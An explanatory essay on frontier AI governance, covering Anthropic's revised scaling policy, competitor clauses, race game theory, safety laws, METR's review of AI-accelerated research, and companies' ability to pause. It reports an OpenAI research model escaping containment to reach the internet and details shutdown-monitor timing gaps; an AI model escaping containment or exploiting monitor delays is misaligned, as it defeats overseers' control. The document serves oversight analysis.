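Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 safeguards. It describes the roadmap's goals as public targets that it will grade itself on, not as hard commitments.

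### Why Anthropic changed the policy

Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act (Anthropic, 2026). But its test results were not clear enough. Its models passed most quick biology tests, so it could not show that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Meanwhile, governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth.

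Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the later requirements alone. It cited a RAND report that calls security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible". Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

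In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the safeguards ready by then without pausing, possibly for years, and felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but his account shows a weakness in any tripwire that a company judges for itself, which is that a more drastic response gives the company more reason to conclude that its model falls just short.

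The old policy did work when its requirements were manageable. Anthropic activated ASL-3 in 2025 without knowing whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, and Karnofsky believes the policy made the company much better at stopping users from extracting weapons advice. There is no comparable case of Anthropic obeying a tripwire that required a long pause, because it changed the policy first.

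### Whether it broke a promise

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund think that dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They argue that a pause would have been a credible sign of danger, while a report that admits the danger but defends deployment would not get the same reaction. They still came to see the update more favourably, because they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause and they prefer an honest policy to a commitment that the company would abandon in practice. They would have liked more promises that Anthropic could keep on its own, such as minimum spending on safety.

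Some commenters on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* were angrier. One objected that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time, and recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another said that people had made career decisions on that basis. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected fundamental revisions and had seen few specifics about who promised what to whom. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, added that some requirements had changed when they became inconvenient.

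The written policy allowed revisions, and since October 2024 it had also said that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor crossed a threshold without equivalent ones. But the old promise had force mainly because people believed it was firmer than that. Anthropic's next promise will probably have less force, particularly as the procedure for revising the policy has barely changed. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose a revision, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees some of the company's decisions. Anthropic may publish the revision on the day it takes effect. A notice period of a few months would give staff, customers and regulators time to object before a tripwire changed.

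Some critics apply a harsher test, which they call retroactive commitments. They ask which tripwires a careful person would have written in 2020, and suggest these would have included AI deceiving people or pretending to share its developers' aims. Models have since done these things or come close, and companies did not stop. The critics think a model possibly having crossed a line is enough to justify a pause, so they conclude that developers should pause now, until safety researchers agree on the right safeguards and companies have put them in place.

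One reply is that people in 2020 knew too little to draw the lines well. Anthropic's 2023 threshold for self-copying AI is a real example, since the company decided a year later that this level of ability did not call for ASL-3 safeguards. An early pause would also have kept researchers from studying more capable models. And in hindsight it is easy to imagine only the lines that models later crossed.

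These are fair points, but a company could repeat them every time a model approached a threshold. Outsiders can check whether the company's revisions tighten its commitments as well as loosen them. Anthropic has added thresholds over the years, but most of its changes to what a threshold requires have loosened the requirement.

### Clauses about competitors

Other companies besides Anthropic also tie their commitments to what others do. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with safety frameworks refer to competitors' models when they assess risk: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

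OpenAI's clause is one of the most detailed. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Meta builds its version into the threshold itself. A model counts as critical only if a catastrophe would not happen without "this particular model", so once one dangerous model is available, a second, equally dangerous model might never count.

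The argument for these clauses is that safeguards have drawbacks and may achieve little if a terrorist can use someone else's model. Williams and colleagues reply that this argument depends on conditions that often aren't met. The terrorist has to know about the other model and be able to switch to it easily, and having both models must be no more useful than having one. The company must also judge a rival's capabilities and safeguards from outside, though it finds even its own hard to assess.

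Some risks grow with every additional unsafe model. If each model has an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is about 2% with two models and nearly 6% with six. The argument for competitor clauses is therefore weakest for loss of control, one of the main dangers in a fast takeoff, and strongest for misuse when an equally capable model is already free to download.

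The clauses can also weaken standards across the industry. If six companies each accept 10% more risk than the one before, the last accepts 77% more risk than the original standard allowed, although no single step looks large. Williams and colleagues note that an aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety measures by arguing that a competitor had caused more deaths.

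### Carlsmith's race

People often compare the AI race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by rushing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither rushed. Carlsmith argues that the risk of extinction can change these incentives. In his example, a country faces a 50% risk of extinction if it builds superintelligence alone, 60% if its rival builds it first, and 10% if neither rushes.

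Suppose each side values extinction at 0, a world it leads at 1, a world its rival leads at 0.5, and a world in which they share power at 0.75. Restraint by both is then worth 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 to each side. Rushing alone is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and holding back while the rival rushes is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. If both rush and each is equally likely to win, the result is worth the average of 0.5 and 0.2, which is 0.35.

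Each side should therefore do what it expects its rival to do, since restraint is worth 0.675 rather than 0.5 if the rival holds back, and rushing is worth 0.35 rather than 0.2 if the rival rushes. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they doubt the others. Restraint can be worthwhile without a treaty if each side has enough confidence in the other. With these values, it is the better choice if the chance that the rival also holds back is above 46%.

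Small changes in what the two sides believe or want can change the game:

| Assumption | Both restrain | You rush alone | Both rush | Rival rushes alone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's risks and the values above | 0.675 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.2 | Stag hunt |
| Each side values a shared world at 0.5 and a rival-led one at 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.08 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Each side thinks its own rush has only a 20% risk | 0.675 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Prisoner's dilemma |
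| Restraint by both still leaves a 40% risk | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.2 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| If both rush, either system can independently cause extinction | 0.675 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.2 | Restraint is always better |

Safety research and shared evidence about risk can partly substitute for a treaty. A side has less reason to rush if it learns that its own rush is as dangerous as its rival's, or if it trusts a shared outcome to protect its interests.

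More competitors make restraint harder. If a company has four rivals, each with an independent 80% chance of holding back, the chance that all four do is only 41%. That is below the 46% it needs for restraint to be worthwhile if one company rushing is enough to spoil the result. Carlsmith also warns that a player who doesn't believe in the danger will rush regardless and would not want an agreement. Karnofsky thinks some companies close to the frontier are in this position and would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. If he is right, promises between the careful companies are not enough, and someone has to be able to stop the others.

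Conditional promises suit a stag hunt because a company has good reason to keep them if its rivals do their part. Anthropic has now made two that could require a delay. Under the first, if it is about to have a model that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams, and no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Under the second, if every competitor at that level can make such an argument, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good. Neither promise applies in the most likely situation, where several companies are close together and some have weak safeguards. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases they don't cover.

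### Publication, audits and liability

Publishing a commitment raises A, what a company loses by breaking it, because staff and outsiders can see when the company falls short. Karnofsky thinks embarrassment, annoyed leaders and poor performance reviews are strong enough incentives to get most safety work done. These incentives are probably too weak to stop a company's main product. *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, which scores governance documents for enforceable provisions, found none in any voluntary framework or company policy.

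Outside auditors make it harder for a company to hide a breach or to judge its own models too kindly. Anthropic's reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, see a nearly unredacted Risk Report, and can publish their disagreements. But the policy requires this review only when a report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it. A separate yearly review checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures but doesn't judge the results, and neither group of reviewers can order a halt.

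Liability raises H by making the company pay for harm to other people. Williams and colleagues point out that a company that weakens its safeguards to match a competitor may be especially exposed to liability, since it can hardly claim not to have foreseen a risk it had already guarded against. Blaming the competitor may not help either. They compare the situation to a worker who develops cancer after exposure at several asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause it. Some courts would hold every mine liable, even though no single one could have prevented the illness.

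However, courts impose liability after the harm, and a company can't pay more than it is worth. If a disaster would cost society $5 trillion and the developer is worth $500 billion, liability makes it consider at most a tenth of the damage. For extinction, liability has no effect, because nobody would be left to sue.

### What the laws require

Legislators have turned parts of the voluntary frameworks into law:

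| Law | What large developers must do | Must they ever stop? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; explain any major change within 30 days; report serious incidents; send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use | Only if their own framework requires it | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, with duties from January 2027 | Publish and follow a similar framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours | Only if their own framework requires it | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
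| The EU's code of practice, a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act | Set criteria for acceptable risk; report to the EU's AI Office on each model's risks and safeguards | Yes, if a model's risks are unacceptable by the developer's own criteria | Under the Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 makes it illegal for a company to ignore its published framework, but the company can still change the framework if it explains why. The law would therefore not have prevented a revision like version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic also keeps a separate compliance framework for its legal duties, so breaking a promise in the policy would not necessarily break the law. A $1 million fine is small compared with the cost of halting a frontier model, though a lawsuit by the state could also damage the company's reputation.

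The EU's code comes closest to a binding if-then commitment, because it covers development as well as release and larger companies face larger fines, but developers choose their own criteria. The code also appears to let them compare their security with that of openly available models, and Williams and colleagues find it unclear whether developers may do the same for other safeguards. None of the three laws sets a capability level at which every developer must stop.

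Carlsmith is fairly pessimistic about domestic regulation, but more hopeful about it than about international rules. He argues that domestic regulation is a natural remedy because solving coordination problems between private companies is one of the state's basic jobs. He would make it illegal for a developer to proceed until a neutral third party certifies that it meets clear safety standards. The rule would not cover foreign competitors unless their governments adopted something similar.

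### Agreements between companies

Companies could instead agree among themselves to stop at the same tripwire. In a stag hunt, this might be enough if they could check on each other. But the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint promise to delay better products can look like a cartel limiting supply.

A safety motive may not protect an agreement between AI companies from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the law does not allow competitors to decide for themselves that competition is too dangerous. An AI agreement would differ, but the companies' lawyers would have to take the precedent seriously.

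Some forms of cooperation carry less legal risk. Companies can generally publish safety research, develop common tests and lobby together for regulation. They can also ask the Department of Justice in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan, although waiting for an answer delays their response. Each company can make its own conditional promise, as Anthropic has, but a public offer to slow down if rivals do the same might attract scrutiny as an invitation to collude. A law that sets one stopping rule for all developers avoids this problem, because companies would be following the law and would not need an agreement with each other.

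## A case from 2026: Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had met the AI R&D threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic wrote the threshold, measured its progress against it and decided when it had been reached. METR examined much of the same evidence from inside the company, so outsiders can follow the case from the threshold's definition to the response, though with large gaps.

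### What counts as twice as fast

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains the two ways to meet the threshold in the policy that took effect in July 2026. The first is for a model to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. In November, Anthropic did not think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, was close to that. The second is for AI to double the pace of progress, so that capabilities improve as much in one year as they would in two at the baseline rate.

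The baseline is the fastest pace that Anthropic sustained before AI contributed much to its research. Suppose its models had usually gained 10 points a year on some index, but 15 a year in their best sustained stretch. They would have to gain 30 points a year, rather than 20, to meet the threshold. Anthropic also compares the current pace with what it would expect without AI's help.

The threshold also requires that automated research plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and that the trend seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues. A company that doubled its pace just by buying more chips would not meet the threshold.

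Anthropic meets the threshold if it either observes a doubling or expects one. Benchmark results come after the research that produced them, so a company that waited for a clear trend would learn of a doubling late. But outsiders can check a forecast less easily than an observation.

Reaching the threshold does not in itself require Anthropic to stop anything. Under the policy, the company aims to record critical AI development activity and have AI search the records for security threats and for worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems, which it calls "eyes on everything". It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of whether its models are aligned, and internal testing that finds jailbreaks better than all the participants in its bug-bounty programmes combined. Only the policy's two conditional promises could require a delay, and both depend on Anthropic's competitors.

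### From "not yet" to "met"

In its first Risk Report, in February, Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey to assess the risks of automated research. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions, and noted that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. It also objected that the argument left out how much AI could accelerate research before fully automating it.

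The second Risk Report followed on 14 August and covered February to July. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic thought that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. It still rated the risk from automated research as low. But *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary for security specialists, says Anthropic was less sure of this than before, because its models had reached the top of its best task-based tests.

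METR also read a private version of the August report, which was less definite than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this figure was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one leading indicator in the private version implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that describing the result as roughly two would have informed the public better than describing it as less than two, which would also be true of 1.2.

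METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not.

Anthropic's published estimates rose over the autumn. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, cites a speed-up of at least 1.5 times from the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 in late September, and about 1.7 from the card for a Haiku model. (A system card is the safety document that accompanies a new model.) Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had to describe its risks to investors. Its statements about acceleration changed quickly:

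| Date and document | What Anthropic wrote |
|---|---|
| 26 October, first filing | It might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
| 2 November, first amendment | This had already happened in the past; it "may imminently meet" the threshold, but had not designated any current model as exceeding it |
| 9 November, system card for Mythos 5.2 | Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
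| 10 November, second amendment | It had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models |

The last two statements are compatible, because the first is about one model and the second is about where the company's research is heading. But the final amendment doesn't identify the future models, or give the size or date of the acceleration Anthropic expects from them.

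### METR's eleven weeks inside the company

METR's main assessment appeared on 5 November, between the two amendments. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work behind it. METR's team, roughly the equivalent of 2.5 full-time employees, worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They did not request or receive access to the unreleased models.

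Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3. Part of the evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. METR compared how fast this score rose before and after October 2025, using unreleased models as well as public ones:

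| Estimate | Current pace relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes all developers' models | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of models and from the assumptions behind the index, such as how task difficulty is distributed. If a model goes from solving 80% of the tasks to 90%, the number of points it gains depends on how much harder the analyst assumes the extra tasks are. METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well, so the range from 1.1 to 2.9 is a better guide to the real uncertainty.

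METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make later progress look faster than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. A slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 could also exaggerate the later increase.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that would have taken a day or two to implement, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

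These results mostly concern tasks with clear answers, and Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that they may not carry over to more complex work. Lorica also notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers can't assess this finding because Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks.

### From a doubled pace to a tenfold speed-up

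Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in this assessment or see the unredacted version. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues in three steps that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up Anthropic's researchers by much more, perhaps tenfold.

The first step separates software from hardware. Capabilities depend on training compute multiplied by the efficiency with which software uses it. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to supply all the extra progress. Let c be the share of past progress that came from compute. For overall progress to run at m times its old pace, software progress must run at

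1 + (m − 1)/(1 − c)

times its old pace. If compute supplied a third of past progress, doubling the overall pace requires software to improve 2.5 times as fast. If compute supplied half, it requires 3 times. Cotra's own estimate is about 2.5 to 3, which she widens to between 2 and 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share in it are uncertain.

The second step goes from software to researchers. They need compute to test their ideas, so working faster helps only partly. Cotra uses a simple formula in which labour and experimental compute matter equally:

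pace of software progress = √(labour × experimental compute).

If experimental compute stays the same, labour has to rise by the square of the software speed-up, so a speed-up of 2 to 3 times requires researchers to get 4 to 9 times as much done.

The third step allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, while the human workforce grows at about its old rate, so AI has to contribute more and more just to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months the necessary speed-up would be about 10 times, though she thinks substantially more or less is plausible. At that speed, each researcher gets through ten days of thinking, reading and coding in one. This is not equivalent to having a team ten times as large, because people in big teams wait for and duplicate one another's work.

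The result is very sensitive to its inputs. The table below applies the first two steps, assuming that compute supplied half of past progress. It varies the overall pace, the share of the extra progress that AI caused, and the weight of labour relative to experimental compute:

| Overall pace and AI's share of the increase | Software speed-up from AI | Researcher speed-up if labour has a weight of 2/3 | Weight of 1/2 | Weight of 1/3 |
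|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times, all from AI | 3.0 | 5.2 | 9.0 | 27 |
| 2 times, 80% from AI | 2.6 | 4.2 | 6.8 | 18 |
| 1.4 times, 80% from AI | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 4.4 |
| 2.9 times, 80% from AI | 4.0 | 8.1 | 16 | 66 |

METR's figure for all developers' models, 1.4, would imply that AI makes researchers two to four times as fast, a much smaller speedup. The estimates also depend on the assumption about experiments. If Anthropic had given its researchers twice as much experimental compute as the old trend predicted, the 9 in the first row would fall to 4.5. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a company can also move chips from other uses to experiments.

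Cotra points out that the tenfold figure fits what Anthropic's staff have reported. In informal Slack polls in October, their average estimate was that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Respondents may have been thinking of the tasks where AI helps most. If the model made them 12 times as fast at half of their work and left the other half unchanged, their overall speed-up would be only 1.8 times, by Amdahl's law.

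Anthropic had published a lower figure earlier in the year, a fourfold gain in productivity from Claude Mythos. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says that, taken literally, this would mean Anthropic valued its AI tools as much as having every technical employee do everything, including meetings, at four times the normal speed. The post calls this very unlikely. Either the productivity gain has grown a great deal since then, or staff are still describing something narrower than Cotra's calculation requires.

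Cotra goes on to argue that the acceleration could compound, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. By her own formula, that would be difficult. Under the assumptions in the first row of the table, progress at four times the old pace would require software to improve 7 times as fast and researchers to work 49 times as fast. Doubling the overall pace again would therefore require researcher speed to rise more than fivefold, even before allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find. AI may well improve that quickly, but a doubling of the pace so far does not show that another will follow within months.

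Even so, the doubling surprised informed people. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### A threshold inside the margin of error

Cotra read METR's assessment and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Someone else could read the same figures and conclude that it had not, because the policy does not settle which estimate counts:

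| Possible rule for crossing the threshold | Result with METR's AECI figures |
|---|---|
| The central estimate is at least 2 | Not crossed (1.9) |
| The confidence interval reaches 2 | Crossed (1.5 to 2.8) |
| The whole confidence interval is above 2 | Not crossed (1.5 to 2.8) |
| The estimate for all developers' models is at least 2 | Not crossed (1.4) |

The difference between 1.9 and 2 is small on the index. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a set of posts on the forum LessWrong, redrew METR's chart and used a trend of about 29 points a year. If that is 1.9 times the old pace, the old pace was about 15 points a year and an exact doubling would be 30.5, only 1.5 points more over a year. Some models that share a date on the chart, and may be versions of the same model, are 1.6 or 1.7 points apart.

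The shape of the trend is also uncertain. dprkay found that a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fits the data quite well. In that case Anthropic did gain about two years of progress in one year, but its continuing pace is below the threshold. The public models alone could fit a jump followed by progress at the old rate, but the unreleased models make that much less likely.

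The baseline is also open to dispute. In August Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused its 2025 speed-up, although it thought AI had been a key factor in sustaining the faster trend. If those other factors alone had raised the pace to 1.3 times its previous level for long enough to count as sustained progress, the threshold would be 2.6 times the previous level, and the same measurements would fall well short of it.

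Even the most careful use of the AECI would not have given a clear answer in November. If the confidence interval is read as a rough probability distribution, there was about an even chance that the true figure was above 2. A company that responds when p > F/(F + M) would act on those odds unless a false alarm would do more harm than a missed danger. That is surely not the case for a response such as better record-keeping, but people could reasonably disagree about a halt of several months.

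A better threshold would specify the index, the baseline period, which models to include and what to do when the interval contains the threshold. It could also have several steps, with an estimate of 1.5 triggering cheap preparations and one of 2 triggering stronger safeguards. Waiting for better tests is unlikely to help much. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported on 20 November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

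### Judging oneself in private

Anthropic's own assessments were close to METR's. The company's private estimate in August was just below 2, METR's in November was about 2, and Anthropic declared the threshold met five days after METR published. Anthropic based that declaration on a forecast, though it could have cited the uncertain data and waited. Mowshowitz praised the company for allowing METR's investigation at all.

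But Anthropic also had much less to lose by declaring the new threshold met, because doing so required no halt. Karnofsky had felt great pressure to find that models fell short of the old thresholds, which could have required a long pause. This episode doesn't show whether Anthropic would have reached the same conclusion if the next training run had depended on it. Large sums were at stake, since the amendment of 2 November also disclosed $895.4 billion of computing commitments, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

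METR was less dependent on Anthropic than a paid consultant would be. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free use of their models. Its rights varied by review. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), though it made no redactions. For the November assessment, METR controlled its methods and conclusions, while Anthropic could redact any information not already public. METR could disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them.

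METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its word "much more than would be ideal". Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including forecasts of how future models would perform. The public can therefore check the AECI analysis but not the evidence that mattered more to METR's judgement. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

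Anthropic said it withheld the details because they could help other AI developers accelerate. This is a serious argument in a race, because publishing methods for faster research could bring a takeoff closer. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, also called the details commercially sensitive, and accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Neither reason applies to showing the evidence to a government confidentially. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full report, which would let legislators judge the evidence without giving it to competitors.

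The secrecy matters most for the decision of 10 November. METR could examine an acceleration that had already appeared in Anthropic's data, but the company based its decision on expectations about models that outsiders know nothing about. If later models improve more slowly than expected, outsiders will not be able to tell whether the forecast was careless or unlucky.

### What Anthropic did about it

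On 12 September, while METR was still collecting its evidence, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly asked the whole industry to slow down. In the filing of 2 November, the company added that it had no plans to let Claude design and build future frontier models without meaningful human oversight and understanding, even if that became technically possible. It was also considering a policy change to preserve human control, according to *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese news site DoNews.

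The filing of 10 November announced no new safeguards. Anthropic wrote that it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications", and that further reports would follow. Two days later, Zinner looked for a separate announcement in the company's newsroom and on its policy page and found none, so people who didn't read the prospectus could easily have missed the news. On 30 November Anthropic announced that it was delaying its next large training run, but the order of events doesn't show that the threshold was the reason.

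The timing is worrying even if Anthropic acted in good faith. If its models did cross the threshold by 15 July, the company took 118 days to say so. At twice the old pace, those 118 days would bring as much progress as almost eight months did before. A planner would have to add that to the buffer before counting any time for the response.

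## Keeping the ability to stop

A pause is an option only if someone can carry it out. In the earlier example, an indicator that caught 80% of fast takeoffs was worth 11.25, assuming that a pause always works after a warning. If it works only two times in three, and a failed pause is as bad as no pause, the indicator is worth 5.25. Making the pause fully reliable would then add 6, twice as much as making the indicator catch every fast takeoff.

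Carlsmith separates the decision to build the ability to pause AI development from the decision to use it. Building it makes sense if society might one day need to stop, but using it makes sense only if the danger at that moment outweighs the downsides of a pause. Carlsmith accepts that it might not, even while a significant risk from misaligned AI remains. He is harsher on people who admit that humanity might have to restrain AI to survive but still oppose restraint. Where survival does require restraint, he writes, their position amounts to "our plan is to die".

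People who disagree about whether to pause AI development can agree on wanting a reliable way to stop it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that safe AI was possible. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) says he wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible. Both would need a working way to stop in order to act on these views.

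### Inside a company

A company needs someone on duty with the authority to halt a job, a working shutdown system, model weights that nobody can steal, and a plan for its staff and customers. An incident at OpenAI in September 2026 tested the first two.

OpenAI was warned early enough about a research model on 20 September, but neither its shutdown system nor its staff were ready to act. The model had gained limited internet access from an environment that should have been offline. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown failed, and staff took another two and a half hours to halt the run by hand. 罗's *小螺号｜OpenAI呼吁“踩刹车”背后* (2026) adds that the team was confused about whether to pause.

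In November, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a new shutdown system of the same name. Monitoring models read the reasoning and actions of the models in training. If they find a serious problem, they send the training job's ID to Control Room, which marks the job as stopped. Every job needs permission each time it asks a model for output, so a stopped job can't get any more. The block can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the permission system briefly stores recent answers, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, all the jobs it covers lose permission.

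The 35 seconds start only when someone, or an automatic rule, has decided to stop. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that, under the procedures OpenAI announced in August, monitors have up to 30 minutes to raise an alert, and staff then have 30 minutes to show that it is false. The decision can therefore take an hour. A faster switch would save little time, but a better monitor or a clearer rule about who decides could save most of that hour. For the most obvious violations, such as a research model reaching the internet, OpenAI's system now pauses the work automatically.

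Control Room covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, and the company is extending it to other research. Control Room can't recall anything a model has already sent outside or stop a copy of the model on someone else's chips, so a pause also depends on keeping the weights secure. If a rival or a criminal group steals them on the first day, the company that pauses gives up its own progress without stopping the thief's.

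Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. The company delayed mainly because it had decided that training its next generation of models called for a higher standard of security and alignment than it had at the time. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company would postpone the start further if necessary.

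Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their work three times in the second half of 2026:

| Pause | What stopped | Reason the company gave | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, two weeks, announced in August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Time to strengthen research environments and extend monitoring | The largest planned run stayed on hold until smaller runs had provided more evidence |
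| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | A research model had gained internet access | Proven fixes and further adversarial tests; the model itself had to start again in a fresh run |
| Anthropic, at least six weeks from November | Pretraining of the next model | Better security for the weights and better alignment; no incident | A higher standard of both |

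These pauses show that leading companies can stop important work for weeks and survive commercially. They are weaker evidence that companies could do so for a year. OpenAI kept its products running, and Anthropic postponed a run, which is easier than interrupting one. Each company also chose when to pause and for how long.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much a company has given up when it announces a pause. Commenters on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) raised this problem within hours. One asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and moved its chips to the next stage of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that faking such a public pause would be very risky, because an employee could expose it. Compute records would be better evidence than either argument. If evaluators inside the company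 could see how many chips each kind of work used before and during the pause, they could report whether total frontier training had fallen.

The plan for staff and customers gets less attention, though it may determine how long a pause can last. Researchers with nothing to do will press for a restart or leave for a competitor. One of the same commenters notes that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which would give some of them work during a pause. Customers are harder to satisfy if the danger lies in a model they already use. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI has separate means of taking its public services offline, but a hospital or a bank would need a fallback. A company could keep an older model ready to take over and tell customers in advance which functions would disappear.

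### What a government would need

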